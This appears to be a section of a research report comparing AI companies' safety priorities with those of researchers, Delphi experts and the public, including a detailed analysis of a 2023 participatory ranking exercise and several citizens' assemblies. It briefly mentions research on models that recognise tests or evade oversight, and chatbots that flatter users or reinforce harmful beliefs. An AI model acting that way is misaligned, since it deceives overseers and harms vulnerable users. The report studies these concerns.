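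The AI safety community has remained fairly separate from critics of present-day AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped 6,442 papers at twelve conferences and measured homophily, the tendency to stick with one's own side, at 83.1%. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

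Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and an "x-risk" ideology for the companies' focus on the model itself. The ideology probably explains the early choice of problems better than it explains research today. Of the safety papers accepted by two leading machine learning conferences in 2026, fewer than one in six had a known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. Silva also found only 28 papers in six years on control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk. But people worried about extinction may see interpretability and alignment training as ways to prevent it, so counting papers by topic can't show why researchers chose those topics.

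Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their list of causes, which includes companies' influence over academic research, rests heavily on their perceptions. Ease of measurement seems the most convincing general explanation because it applies to both universities and companies. But it doesn't explain why companies with months of private conversations have published so little about dependence. Commercial incentives and liability are more plausible explanations for that.

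### What AI researchers say worries them

People's research topics are an unreliable guide to their fears, so it helps to ask them directly. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London did this for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, but the analysed responses come to about 4% of the invitations, so people with strong views could easily be overrepresented. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results describe the academic field much better than company staff.

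One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 of the answers into categories. The most common worry was malicious use, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5% and existential risk for 3.4%, about the same as overuse of AI (3.3%). Deskilling accounted for 2.3%, and one person in that group wrote, "I may become lazy and lose some parts of my skills".

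O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure for existential risk as a corrective to public debate, which gives the subject far more prominence. The figure is fair evidence against the idea that most AI researchers think about extinction before anything else. But respondents could name only one main worry, so the survey can't show how many worry about extinction at all. If 100 researchers all considered extinction a serious danger but fraud slightly more urgent, they would all name fraud, and the survey would record no concern about extinction. Likewise, 7.1% named jobs, but the other researchers may also worry about unemployment.

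The results also depend on how answers are grouped. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were listed separately from existential risk. Together, the four come to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell under more than one heading. Overuse, uncritical use and deskilling add up to nearly 9%, with the same caveat. Grouped this way, similar numbers of researchers worry about losing control of AI and about relying on it too much, and neither is a fringe concern.

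Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who thought it inevitable were also much less likely to name hype. Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias. All the researchers answered more than two years ago, before OpenAI judged that one of its models had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and their priorities may have changed since.

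The survey also let researchers choose possible harms from a list that the UK's Office for National Statistics had given to members of the public in 2023. The top three for both groups were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. The overlap is real, though a fixed list makes agreement easier.

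The two groups disagreed more about whether AI is worthwhile. Only 9% of the researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no major differences when they checked the British researchers separately.

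Most of the researchers also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. The question covered all AI research, so the answers don't directly measure opinion of the companies' safety agendas. They do suggest that many people in the field see the companies' priorities as different from their own.

### How specialists rank the risks

Asking people to name a single worry produces a scattered list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 specialists in AI risk and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 24 risks they rated came from an MIT project that had combined 74 earlier frameworks.

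For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has a much lower threshold for deaths and a somewhat higher one for financial losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take additional measures, then assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table below gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

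| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without extra measures | Chance with practical measures | Experts naming it in their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the five most named |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
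| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | Outside the five most named |

The average scores are so close that the order within this group means little. Environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, were not in the top five for severity, but the experts gave each a chance of catastrophe above 10% even with practical measures. One participant argued that inequality is deeply entrenched and that automation could destroy jobs while enriching the owners of AI systems.

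The last column comes from a separate question in which everyone saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth on that question but twentieth for severity. Neither ranking is the correct one, because a person can be more concerned about a likely, moderate harm than about an unlikely disaster. The two groups of respondents also differed, since as few as 34 experts rated the severity of some risks.

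These probabilities deserve some scepticism. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and that subject specialists often think extreme outcomes more likely than proven forecasters do. Most of the experts who rated each risk specialise in it, and they may be inclined to think their subject important. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, but it doesn't show where money would do the most good, because the experts did not judge how easy each risk would be to reduce.

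More than 100 people from 13 countries reached a consensus in Singapore in May 2026 on which technical research should come first. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as academics, officials and members of civil society. The group singled out research on preventing and withstanding misuse, on the safety of models that anyone can download and modify, and on models that recognise tests or evade human oversight. Their examples of misuse included cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent.

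The participants also put mental health on the list, after chatbots had been involved in suicides. They called for studies of models that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, monitoring to identify vulnerable users, and real-world trials of mental health effects with a gradual rollout, as for a new medicine. This work would go well beyond checking whether a chatbot's replies follow a policy. The participants did not rank the topics, and they left out policy research, so much of the possible work on job loss or the concentration of power was excluded. A text that so many people have to accept also tends to omit whatever they disagree about.

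### Where the companies part from their own field

The companies' priorities differ from their field's and the public's, but on some harms the gap is smaller than critics often suggest. Weapons and cyberattacks were near the top of both rankings in the Delphi study, and malicious use came first among the researchers' own answers. A company that holds back a model because it could help someone attack a hospital's computers is acting on a widely shared concern.

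The clearest disagreement is over harms to society as a whole. False information ranked high with the British public, the AI researchers and the Delphi experts, yet OpenAI's framework no longer covers persuasion, and Google's critical level for manipulation covers only part of the problem. Job loss came fourth among the researchers' own answers, and the concentration of power was among the most severe risks in the Delphi study, but none of the three companies' frameworks has a threshold for either. The concentration of power is awkward for a company to assess because the company's own success may add to it.

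The wider field is much closer to the companies on overreliance and emotional dependence, which both give little attention. Only ten papers in 18,000 cover these harms, and the Delphi experts ranked overreliance near the bottom for severity. Anyone who thinks these harms deserve more attention therefore has to persuade academics and safety specialists as well as company managers. The Singapore priorities suggest that some in the field have begun to take the mental health side seriously, and the Delphi experts ranked overreliance a good deal higher in their more personal list of concerns than in their severity scores.

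The Delphi experts only partly agreed with the argument that social harms are a matter for governments. They gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a high degree of responsibility, but gave the developers of general-purpose AI just as much for nearly all 24 risks. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

Some companies have already written broader rules. Silva notes that the framework of the chipmaker NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. The framework of the language model developer Cohere covers harm from ordinary use without malicious intent, including discriminatory outcomes.

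## How a public process turns concerns into a ranked list

Like the companies' lists, public lists of concerns depend on choices, most of which the organisers make. A full process has seven steps. A sponsor settles the question, and organisers recruit participants and brief them. The participants discuss the issue, moderators sort what they have written, everyone votes, and the organisers report the results. A concern can be added, dropped or reworded at any step.

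The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is an American nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public a say over new technology. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a public exercise in ranking AI risks. Over two weeks in June 2023, CIP asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a discussion with some of the participants, consider the results and respond to them, but it did not promise to adopt any of them.

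### Sponsor and question

The question organisers ask the public determines which concerns count as answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists a project with Anthropic on the principles people want AI to follow. It also lists one with Creative Commons, which publishes copyright licences, on how Creative Commons should respond when developers train AI on licensed work. Someone afraid of losing their job to AI would have struggled to raise that fear in either project.

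For the exercise with OpenAI, CIP wanted results that could lead to new evaluations, because evaluations are specific enough to act on and a company can keep adding to them. Internally, it asked which risks and harms of large language models the public wanted to measure and reduce, and how. Participants completed a broader prompt, an unfinished sentence about "making AI safe for the public" that ended "I want to make sure". They could complete it equally well with a demand for regulation or a fear of a particular harm, but the wording is awkward for anyone who thinks AI cannot be made safe.

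CIP also wrote the first 92 statements, so that early participants had something to vote on. These "seed" statements covered the nature of the harm, the people it affects, and who should measure and reduce it. Seed statements can add concerns that few participants would have thought of, but they also suggest what sort of answer the organisers expect. Salganik and Levy, whose wiki-survey method CIP used, note that people tend to confine themselves to the choices on offer.

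### Recruitment, and the odds of finding someone who knows

CIP matched its 1,000 participants to the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. A group matched this way can still include nobody who knows about a rare harm.

Suppose a share p of the population knows of a harm, perhaps because it happened to them. The probability that one randomly chosen person does not know of it is 1 - p. For n people chosen independently, the probability that none of them knows is (1 - p)^n, so the probability that at least one does is:

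1 - (1 - p)^n

The organisers learn of a harm only if someone who knows about it mentions it. If only half of those who know would speak up, p/2 replaces p in the formula. The table shows the results for several group sizes.

| People in the group | Someone knows, if 1% of the population does | Someone knows and speaks up, if half would | Someone knows, if 0.1% of the population does |
|---|---|---|---|
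| 12 | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| 40 | 33% | 18% | 4% |
| 90 | 60% | 36% | 9% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 63% |

To have a 95% chance of including someone who knows of a harm, organisers need about 300 people if 1% of the population knows of it, and about 3,000 if 0.1% does.

These figures overstate how well large surveys find harms, because most people who take a survey write nothing. CIP's 1,000 participants contributed 44 of the statements in the final pool, about one for every 23 people. If only one in twenty of those who knew of a harm described it, the figure for 1,000 people would fall from nearly 100% to 39%, about the same as for a 90-person assembly in which half of those who knew would speak up. The formula also assumes random recruitment. Organisers who already suspect that a particular group has suffered a harm can find out with far fewer participants by inviting people from that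 group.

A large survey's second advantage is precision. The usual margin of error on a percentage is about 3 points with 1,000 people and 15 with 40. An assembly's advantage is that its members spend much more time on the question. If 1,000 people each spend ten minutes on a survey, they give it 167 hours, or about 24 seven-hour working days. By the OECD averages given earlier, the members of a 34-person citizens' jury give about 140 days in total, and those of a 90-person assembly nearly 1,700. An assembly member who knows of an unusual harm can describe what happened, answer objections and change other people's minds, while a survey participant has only a sentence or two to explain it.

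Sponsors can combine the two by collecting concerns from a large survey and asking a smaller group to examine them. CIP did this, though its second group had only six people.

### Briefings and wording

People new to a subject need some information before they can say much about it, but a briefing can also supply the concerns that the organisers later report. One survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told people that some AI programs had broken regulations without being told to, given incorrect information, made flawed decisions or treated some groups unfairly. These are real problems, but someone already worried about a teenager's attachment to a chatbot would not have found that concern on the list.

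In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a briefing can change people's views. They analysed answers from 815 Americans who completed surveys before and after reading a packet of articles about AI. Four of the packets neutrally explained either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Two of these described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", and two avoided such language. A fifth packet warned of severe dangers to society.

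The human-like language made little or no difference, while the warnings changed people's views substantially. Organisers should therefore worry less about whether a briefing describes a model as thinking and more about which dangers it covers. However, the warning packet was more one-sided than a careful organiser would hand out, and the experiment measured only the immediate effect. Reassuring material can also change people's views. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a study of 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation among those who received them.

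The wording of a poll question sometimes affects the answers less than critics expect. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69% supported one. YouGov then asked three separate groups different versions of the question. Support was 58% in the group given no background, 61% in the group given the leaders' warning, and 60% in the group also given the case against a pause. Support in the first poll, which used the same warning, was 8 points higher than in the second group, while the three versions differed by at most 3 points.

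Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 21% of likely voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI systems when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, but 63% did when the alternative was no rules at all. Reporting either figure alone could be accurate but misleading.

Pollsters can check for such effects by giving different people different versions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February 2026 survey on AI, randomly assigned people to one of two forms, which makes it possible to compare wordings or question order. Organisers of larger public processes could do the same with their briefings.

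### Discussion and expert speakers

CIP's 1,000 voters did not discuss anything with one another. In an assembly, one member's story may remind others of something similar, and the group can take up a concern that nobody had listed. Discussion can also lead the group to drop a concern if confident members dismiss it, or to make it vague by settling for wording everyone can accept.

Expert speakers may have more influence than the discussion itself. *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings* (Muradova, Walker and Colli, 2020) examines the Irish Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 members heard 21 speakers on climate change and made 13 recommendations. The researchers watched recordings of the talks, rated how well each speaker communicated, and checked which proposals the members adopted. Members were more likely to adopt proposals from clear, convincing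 speakers who connected the subject to everyday life, especially when other speakers repeated those proposals. Experts succeeded by making many proposals, and non-experts by making one simple and distinctive point.

This evidence suggests that an assembly could leave a neglected AI harm off its final list because the only person who raised it communicated poorly. But it comes from one assembly with 21 speakers, and the best communicators may also have had the best proposals. Muradova and colleagues also describe an Australian citizens' jury whose members changed their minds mainly after receiving information, before deliberating together. If that is typical, the choice of speakers is one of the organisers' most important decisions.

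Newig reviewed 92 studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* and found substantial evidence that experts influence what assemblies recommend. Newig does not regard this as a problem in itself, since members come partly to learn. The risk of undue influence is greatest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the organisers choose similar experts or do not explain their choices. Members were better at forming independent judgements when they had plenty of time, heard experts who disagreed and had neutral facilitators. A one-day consultation on AI is at risk of undue influence because it is short and highly technical, and many of the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them.

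Organisers have some standard safeguards. Involve's *Generative learning*, a guide to running assemblies, recommends that members choose at least some of the witnesses and write their own questions, and that organisers tell witnesses to support the discussion without leading it. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts et al., 2022) found that the organisers of 23 mini-publics took great care to recruit representative citizens. It recommends that organisers also report openly how they choose expert witnesses.

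### Moderation

CIP wrote its moderation rules in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive statements, and anything irrelevant. It also removed statements that it "could not action on", and gave the example "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

That last rule removed a position on AI safety that some people sincerely hold. The rule makes sense for an exercise meant to produce evaluations, since no test could satisfy someone who wants no AI. But as a result, the ranking doesn't show how many Americans would have put that view first. Bachrach and Baratz worried about this kind of narrowing, although here the organisers published the rule and anyone can object to it. The organisers could have kept such statements in the vote and reported separately that a company couldn't test them.

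Removing duplicates also discards information about how many people raised a concern unprompted. If fifty people write that they fear for their jobs, only one such statement needs to stay in the pool, and its score will depend on votes alone. In the New York wiki survey described earlier, city staff admitted 244 of the residents' 464 ideas to the vote and left out the rest as duplicates or as inappropriate. CIP's report gives no such count.

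The organisers also rewrote some statements whose grammar was confusing. This can help voters judge the idea rather than the wording, but it can also change what the writer meant. Errors left in place can distort the vote too. One statement in the final pool asks to make sure that the model "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with". The writer probably left out a "not". If voters saw it in that form, its low score is weak evidence of whether Americans mind chatbots that flatter them.

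### Pairwise voting and the priority score

After moderation the pool held 136 statements, 92 from CIP and 44 from participants. Voters saw two at a time and chose the one that mattered more to them. The software, All Our Ideas, came from Salganik and Levy's project, and CIP called the result for each statement its priority score. Salganik and Levy give the website's formula for a statement with w wins and l losses:

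score = 100 × (w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

A statement's score estimates how often it would beat another statement chosen at random. A new statement with no votes starts at 50, and one with 200 wins and 98 losses scores 67, the same as the top statement in CIP's survey. A score of 67 means the statement would win about two times in three, not that 67% of Americans share the concern.

The table summarises the five highest and five lowest statements.

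| Rank | What the voter wants to make sure of | Priority score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and don't over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| 3 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| 4 | AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how each part works | 63 |
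| 132 | People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| 133 | The model repeats what its user will agree with (probably missing a "not") | 37 |
| 134 | Governments regulate AI like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| 136 | Nobody regulates AI, and it can "run wild" | 20 |

Participants wrote only a third of the statements in CIP's ranking, but they wrote all of the top five. If authorship had made no difference to the ranking, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. Participants also wrote most of the top ten in the New York survey, and seven of the top ten in a similar one for the OECD. Salganik and Levy explain those two results partly by volume, because participants had supplied most of the ideas and the best of a large, varied collection tends to be very good. Volume cannot explain CIP's result, because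 participants there supplied a minority of the statements.

Breadth may explain some of the ranking. Hardly anyone objects to the statement that AI should help people and not hurt them, so it will outrank most statements about specific fears. The top-ranked statement combines two concerns, public understanding and overreliance, and people could have voted for it because of either one. CIP's category for effects on thinking skills, which is close to overreliance, ranked only twelfth of 15. The survey is therefore good evidence that many people found the combined statement persuasive, but weaker evidence that overreliance was their greatest fear.

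Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) treats CIP's top five as proof that the public "expanded" an expert agenda. The foundation provides the survey platform, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Salganik and Levy distinguish new information from new wording. In New York, for example, city staff already spoke of protecting the water supply, but a resident's rewording that named fracking ranked first. CIP's top five look more like new wording than new information, since regulation and misuse were familiar subjects by 2023.

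Pairwise voting makes voters set priorities, and a campaigner cannot easily push up one statement because the software decides which pairs each person sees. But under the website's simple formula, somebody who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of somebody who votes once, so even a representative sample of people can produce unrepresentative votes. Salganik and Levy built a slower statistical model that corrects for this. In their two surveys, its scores closely matched the simple formula's, with a correlation of about 0.95.

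A score also depends on the other statements in the pool, much as support for a ban depended on the alternative offered in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Adding twenty weak statements would raise the scores of all the strong ones. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) notes that pairwise comparison may be a poor fit when people could reasonably give several options the same weight. This partly applies to safety tests, because a company can test for both weapons and emotional dependence, and a voter who chose weapons every time might still want both.

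Rare harms are at a particular disadvantage. Someone who has watched a relative withdraw into conversations with a chatbot may write an excellent statement about it, but most voters have seen nothing similar. The statement about attachment to chatbots came fifth from last. Americans may have considered that harm and judged it minor, or they may not yet have met anyone affected by it.

### From votes to findings

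CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged their scores. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, followed by misuse, the highest-ranked category about a specific risk. CIP concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any particular danger. This could be a sensible preference, because a competent regulator can deal with many risks, including some that nobody has thought of. It could also be that broad statements tend to score higher than narrow ones.

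How statements are grouped affects the ranking. The oversight and understanding categories had only five statements each, so one or two popular statements could raise the whole category. The misuse category combined scams, hacking, surveillance and weapons, each of which might have ranked differently alone. CIP's counts for the 15 categories add up to 166, but the pool held 136 statements, so some were apparently counted more than once.

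CIP had better evidence for its finding that people rejected a "Wild West" approach to AI. A statement calling for regulation ranked second, a statement against it ranked last, and complaints about heavy-handed rules were by far the lowest category. Support for regulation still had limits, since the comparison with nuclear weapons ranked third from last.

Six participants then met OpenAI staff at a roundtable. CIP had contacted the first few people who volunteered and spoken to each for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious and available, so they were not a representative sample of the public. Their comments helped explain the winning statement far more than a score could. One compared AI to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to remember routes. She feared the same for independent thinking and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another worried that AI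 would come to make better decisions than people, and that governments would rely on it until people lost control over their lives. A third had learned only at the meeting that he could not generally teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, and wished this were easier to find out.

CIP drew on these conversations to define overreliance as people engaging less in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically and neglecting other sources of information. A researcher could test for parts of this definition, which is a clear improvement on the original statement, but the wording is now the organisers' own. CIP recommended that companies create evaluations for overreliance and study its effects on skills over a longer period. It also recommended monitoring the effects of models after release, showing that usage rules are enforced, sharing data on how people use AI, explaining the technology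 better, and setting up more forums for public input.

OpenAI replied in the same report that its system card for GPT-4, the model it had released that March, already discussed overreliance. It agreed that the problem needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. The system card, part of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), did discuss the problem. Three months before the survey, it warned that dependence on the model could make it harder for people to learn new skills or make them lose important ones. It also warned that one remedy, having the model express doubt about its answers, could lead users to trust it more because it seemed careful.

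OpenAI discussed the risk of overreliance in the system card but had not published a measure of it. CIP's process gave the company a public reason to develop one. In its reply, OpenAI set no date for a test and did not answer the six recommendations individually, but said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with them. It also said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. CIP does not explain whether their votes counted alongside those of the representative sample.

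### The charge that participation is publicity

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against "participation-washing", in which an organisation claims credit for involving people who have no real influence. It distinguishes three kinds of participation. The first is work that improves AI, such as labelling images or solving the puzzles on login pages, which people often do without pay or without knowing it. The second is consultation, which briefly asks people for their views. The third is participation as justice, a long partnership in which the people affected help decide what gets built. CIP's survey and roundtable were consultation. Sloane and colleagues note that consultation can become a performance, as when a city requires a developer to hold workshops and the experts then ignore what residents say.

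*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument, although most of its authors worked at Google or DeepMind. It quotes Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful "claim that all sides were considered". It also argues that a process run by a private company cannot substitute for democratic politics. People in a company's consultation have only what the company offers them, and they lack the right that citizens have to hold their government to account.

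*Going public* (2023) drew on interviews with people at commercial AI laboratories and concluded that the companies probably made little use of public participation. It was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and staff often had to justify it by its effect on revenue. One interviewee feared that companies would use what people told them as a "marketing veneer of responsible AI". The paper puts citizens' juries near the top of Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen power and surveys at the bottom. But the form of a process seems a poor guide to its power, since even a survey would have a great deal of power if its result automatically triggered a new test.

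The 2023 process gives the critics some support. OpenAI's forum published an article about the partnership, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023), on 29 September, before CIP's report came out in October, so the company could take credit for listening before it had publicly answered anything. But the process also recommended that companies disclose how people use their products and prove that they enforce their own rules, which an exercise designed only as publicity would be unlikely to do. CIP also published the roundtable's transcript and the full list of seed statements, and the funders it names are foundations and charitable funds, not OpenAI.

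Independent oversight can make such a process more credible. CIP suggests that companies work with outside organisations under written agreements, or accept independent governance like that of Meta's Oversight Board for decisions about social media posts. An advisory group with members from several sides could also approve the question, the briefing and the moderation rules before anyone votes. Sloane and colleagues also recommend fair pay for participants and a public database of failed attempts at participation, so that organisers can learn from them.

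A duty to respond lets outsiders check whether a company listened. CIP secured a weak version of this duty, and OpenAI met it with two paragraphs. A stronger version would require the company to accept or reject each recommendation by a fixed date, give its reasons and name the person responsible for any work it accepts, though the company could still reject every recommendation. Birhane and colleagues caution that many benefits of participation, such as trust and shared knowledge, are gradual and hard to measure, so even a full set of written answers would leave out part of what a good process achieves.

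## What assemblies and panels asked for, compared with company priorities

Members of the public who have discussed AI at length mostly ask for laws, training, independent oversight and help for workers. They seldom ask a company to test a model for a particular danger or to withhold it. Their requests are therefore hard to compare directly with the companies' safety agendas, which deal mainly with what a model can do. But several concerns that recur across public processes have no threshold in the main release rules.

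### Two panels with broad questions

The People's Panel on AI brought together 11 people from across England in 2023 to follow the Bletchley summit from outside. Connected by Data, a British organisation that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, ran the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others. Over four days, members attended some of the public events around the summit, questioned experts, tried out generative AI tools and deliberated with the help of professional facilitators.

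Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* lists the panel's seven recommendations, which include a global governing body for AI, a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, public education, and retraining that employers could help pay for. Another recommendation, close to an engineering requirement, was that developers keep something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would protect their trade secrets but let investigators see what had happened when a model went wrong.

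The members were more specific about harms in their discussions. According to the organisers of the AI Fringe events, members worried about social media's effects on mental health and the truth, and about AI destroying jobs or making them worse. They discussed red lines that AI should not cross, such as abusing personal data, using profiling to discriminate, and replacing human contact where human contact is best. They also wanted laws with penalties, and one member asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

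After reviewing the week's debates, the panel wanted more discussion of the climate, the power of technologists, and current harms. It also wanted practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Such weapons rarely come up in public processes, but these members had just spent a week around a summit on frontier AI.

EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised a larger assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies to a questionnaire. Of the people who replied, 177 were willing and able to give up four days, about one in forty of those invited. The organisers then drew 40 participants from these volunteers in a weighted lottery.

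The participants settled on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI output, and responsible practices. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force on cybercrime. They also proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human creations, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people keep meeting. In their preamble they asked for particular care with young people, who might become dependent on AI, and called for limits on AI systems' power to decide on their own.

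Participants in the Swiss assembly sorted their proposals into those for society and those for policymakers, with no separate list for AI companies. This format left little room for demands on developers, so the absence of a proposed safety test does not show that participants thought companies test enough.

The choice of speakers may also have mattered. The main expert was Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly and helped to fund it. His opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. One of the participants' final proposals was for lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. They may well have decided this on its merits. They gave EPFL an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, though people new to a subject can't easily tell what a briefing has left out.

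The two panels met two years apart, in different countries and under different organisers, and both asked for public education, help for displaced workers and stronger public authority over AI. This makes it less likely that these demands were due to who happened to take part. But the evidence comes from only 51 people in two rich European countries.

### Forums about AI agents

Companies have supported public processes with narrower questions. The largest recent one was about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll of 503 people from the United States and India, in partnership with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants received briefing materials that academics and nonprofits had checked for balance, talked in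 small groups online and put questions to experts.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists its guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action. They also preferred an agent that asked about their cultural norms to one that guessed from their location or language.

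A company could act on these findings quickly, for example by adding a confirmation step before an agent pays a bill. However, the questions assumed that agents were coming. Someone who thought an agent would take their job could have said so in a small group, but that would not have answered either question. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. Cohere may have read public opinion well, or the questions may have stayed close to what the companies were already prepared to do. Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions describes the difficulty of telling these two explanations apart.

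OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the six partners, so the forum provides little evidence of how the companies with the best-known release rules respond to the public. All three, along with Meta, have commissioned their own deliberative projects. A paper by Malkin and Alnemr, summarised in The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, examines what the sponsors asked for and what resulted. Stanford has announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader scope.

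The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran the 2023 exercise with OpenAI, has tried to reach many more countries with its Global Dialogues, a series of consultations on AI. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, counts six rounds, more than 10,000 participants and more than 70 countries. CIP also joined the Stanford project and devoted one round to agents. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the aim as learning how much leeway agents should have and how people would trade convenience and speed against privacy and oversight. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* examines people's views on permission and human backup, and how trust differs between regions. The breadth is valuable, but a consultation on this scale gives each participant far less time than the Swiss assembly did.

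Participants in the Stanford forum consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. The same demand had the strongest agreement of any statement in the Swiss survey, where 90% of respondents said that AI systems should always tell people when they are interacting with a machine, and only 2% disagreed. The request is modest and easy to check, but it concerns product design and falls outside the companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

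### Processes in Asia and Latin America

Stanford and Meta have also been involved in much of the deliberation outside Europe and North America. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national poll in which 1,068 people took an initial survey and 271 completed a second one after deliberating. Before deliberating, participants were most excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for social interaction. The Swiss participants took a similar view of AI companionship, urging people to keep human friends.

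Brazil was one of four countries in a Meta forum with 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a deliberative poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information. The poll's title presents AI as a remedy for false information, whereas most public lists treat it as a cause. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a meeting where people discussed Chile, where public engagement has been part of AI policymaking, and planned a citizens' track for the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI. Detailed results from Africa are harder to find.

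Several of these processes left people more positive about AI. Participants in the Swiss assembly viewed it more favourably at the end, a statistically significant change. A facilitator of the People's Panel noticed that some members left less fearful and more confident that they could challenge bad uses. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that in Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after a Meta forum.

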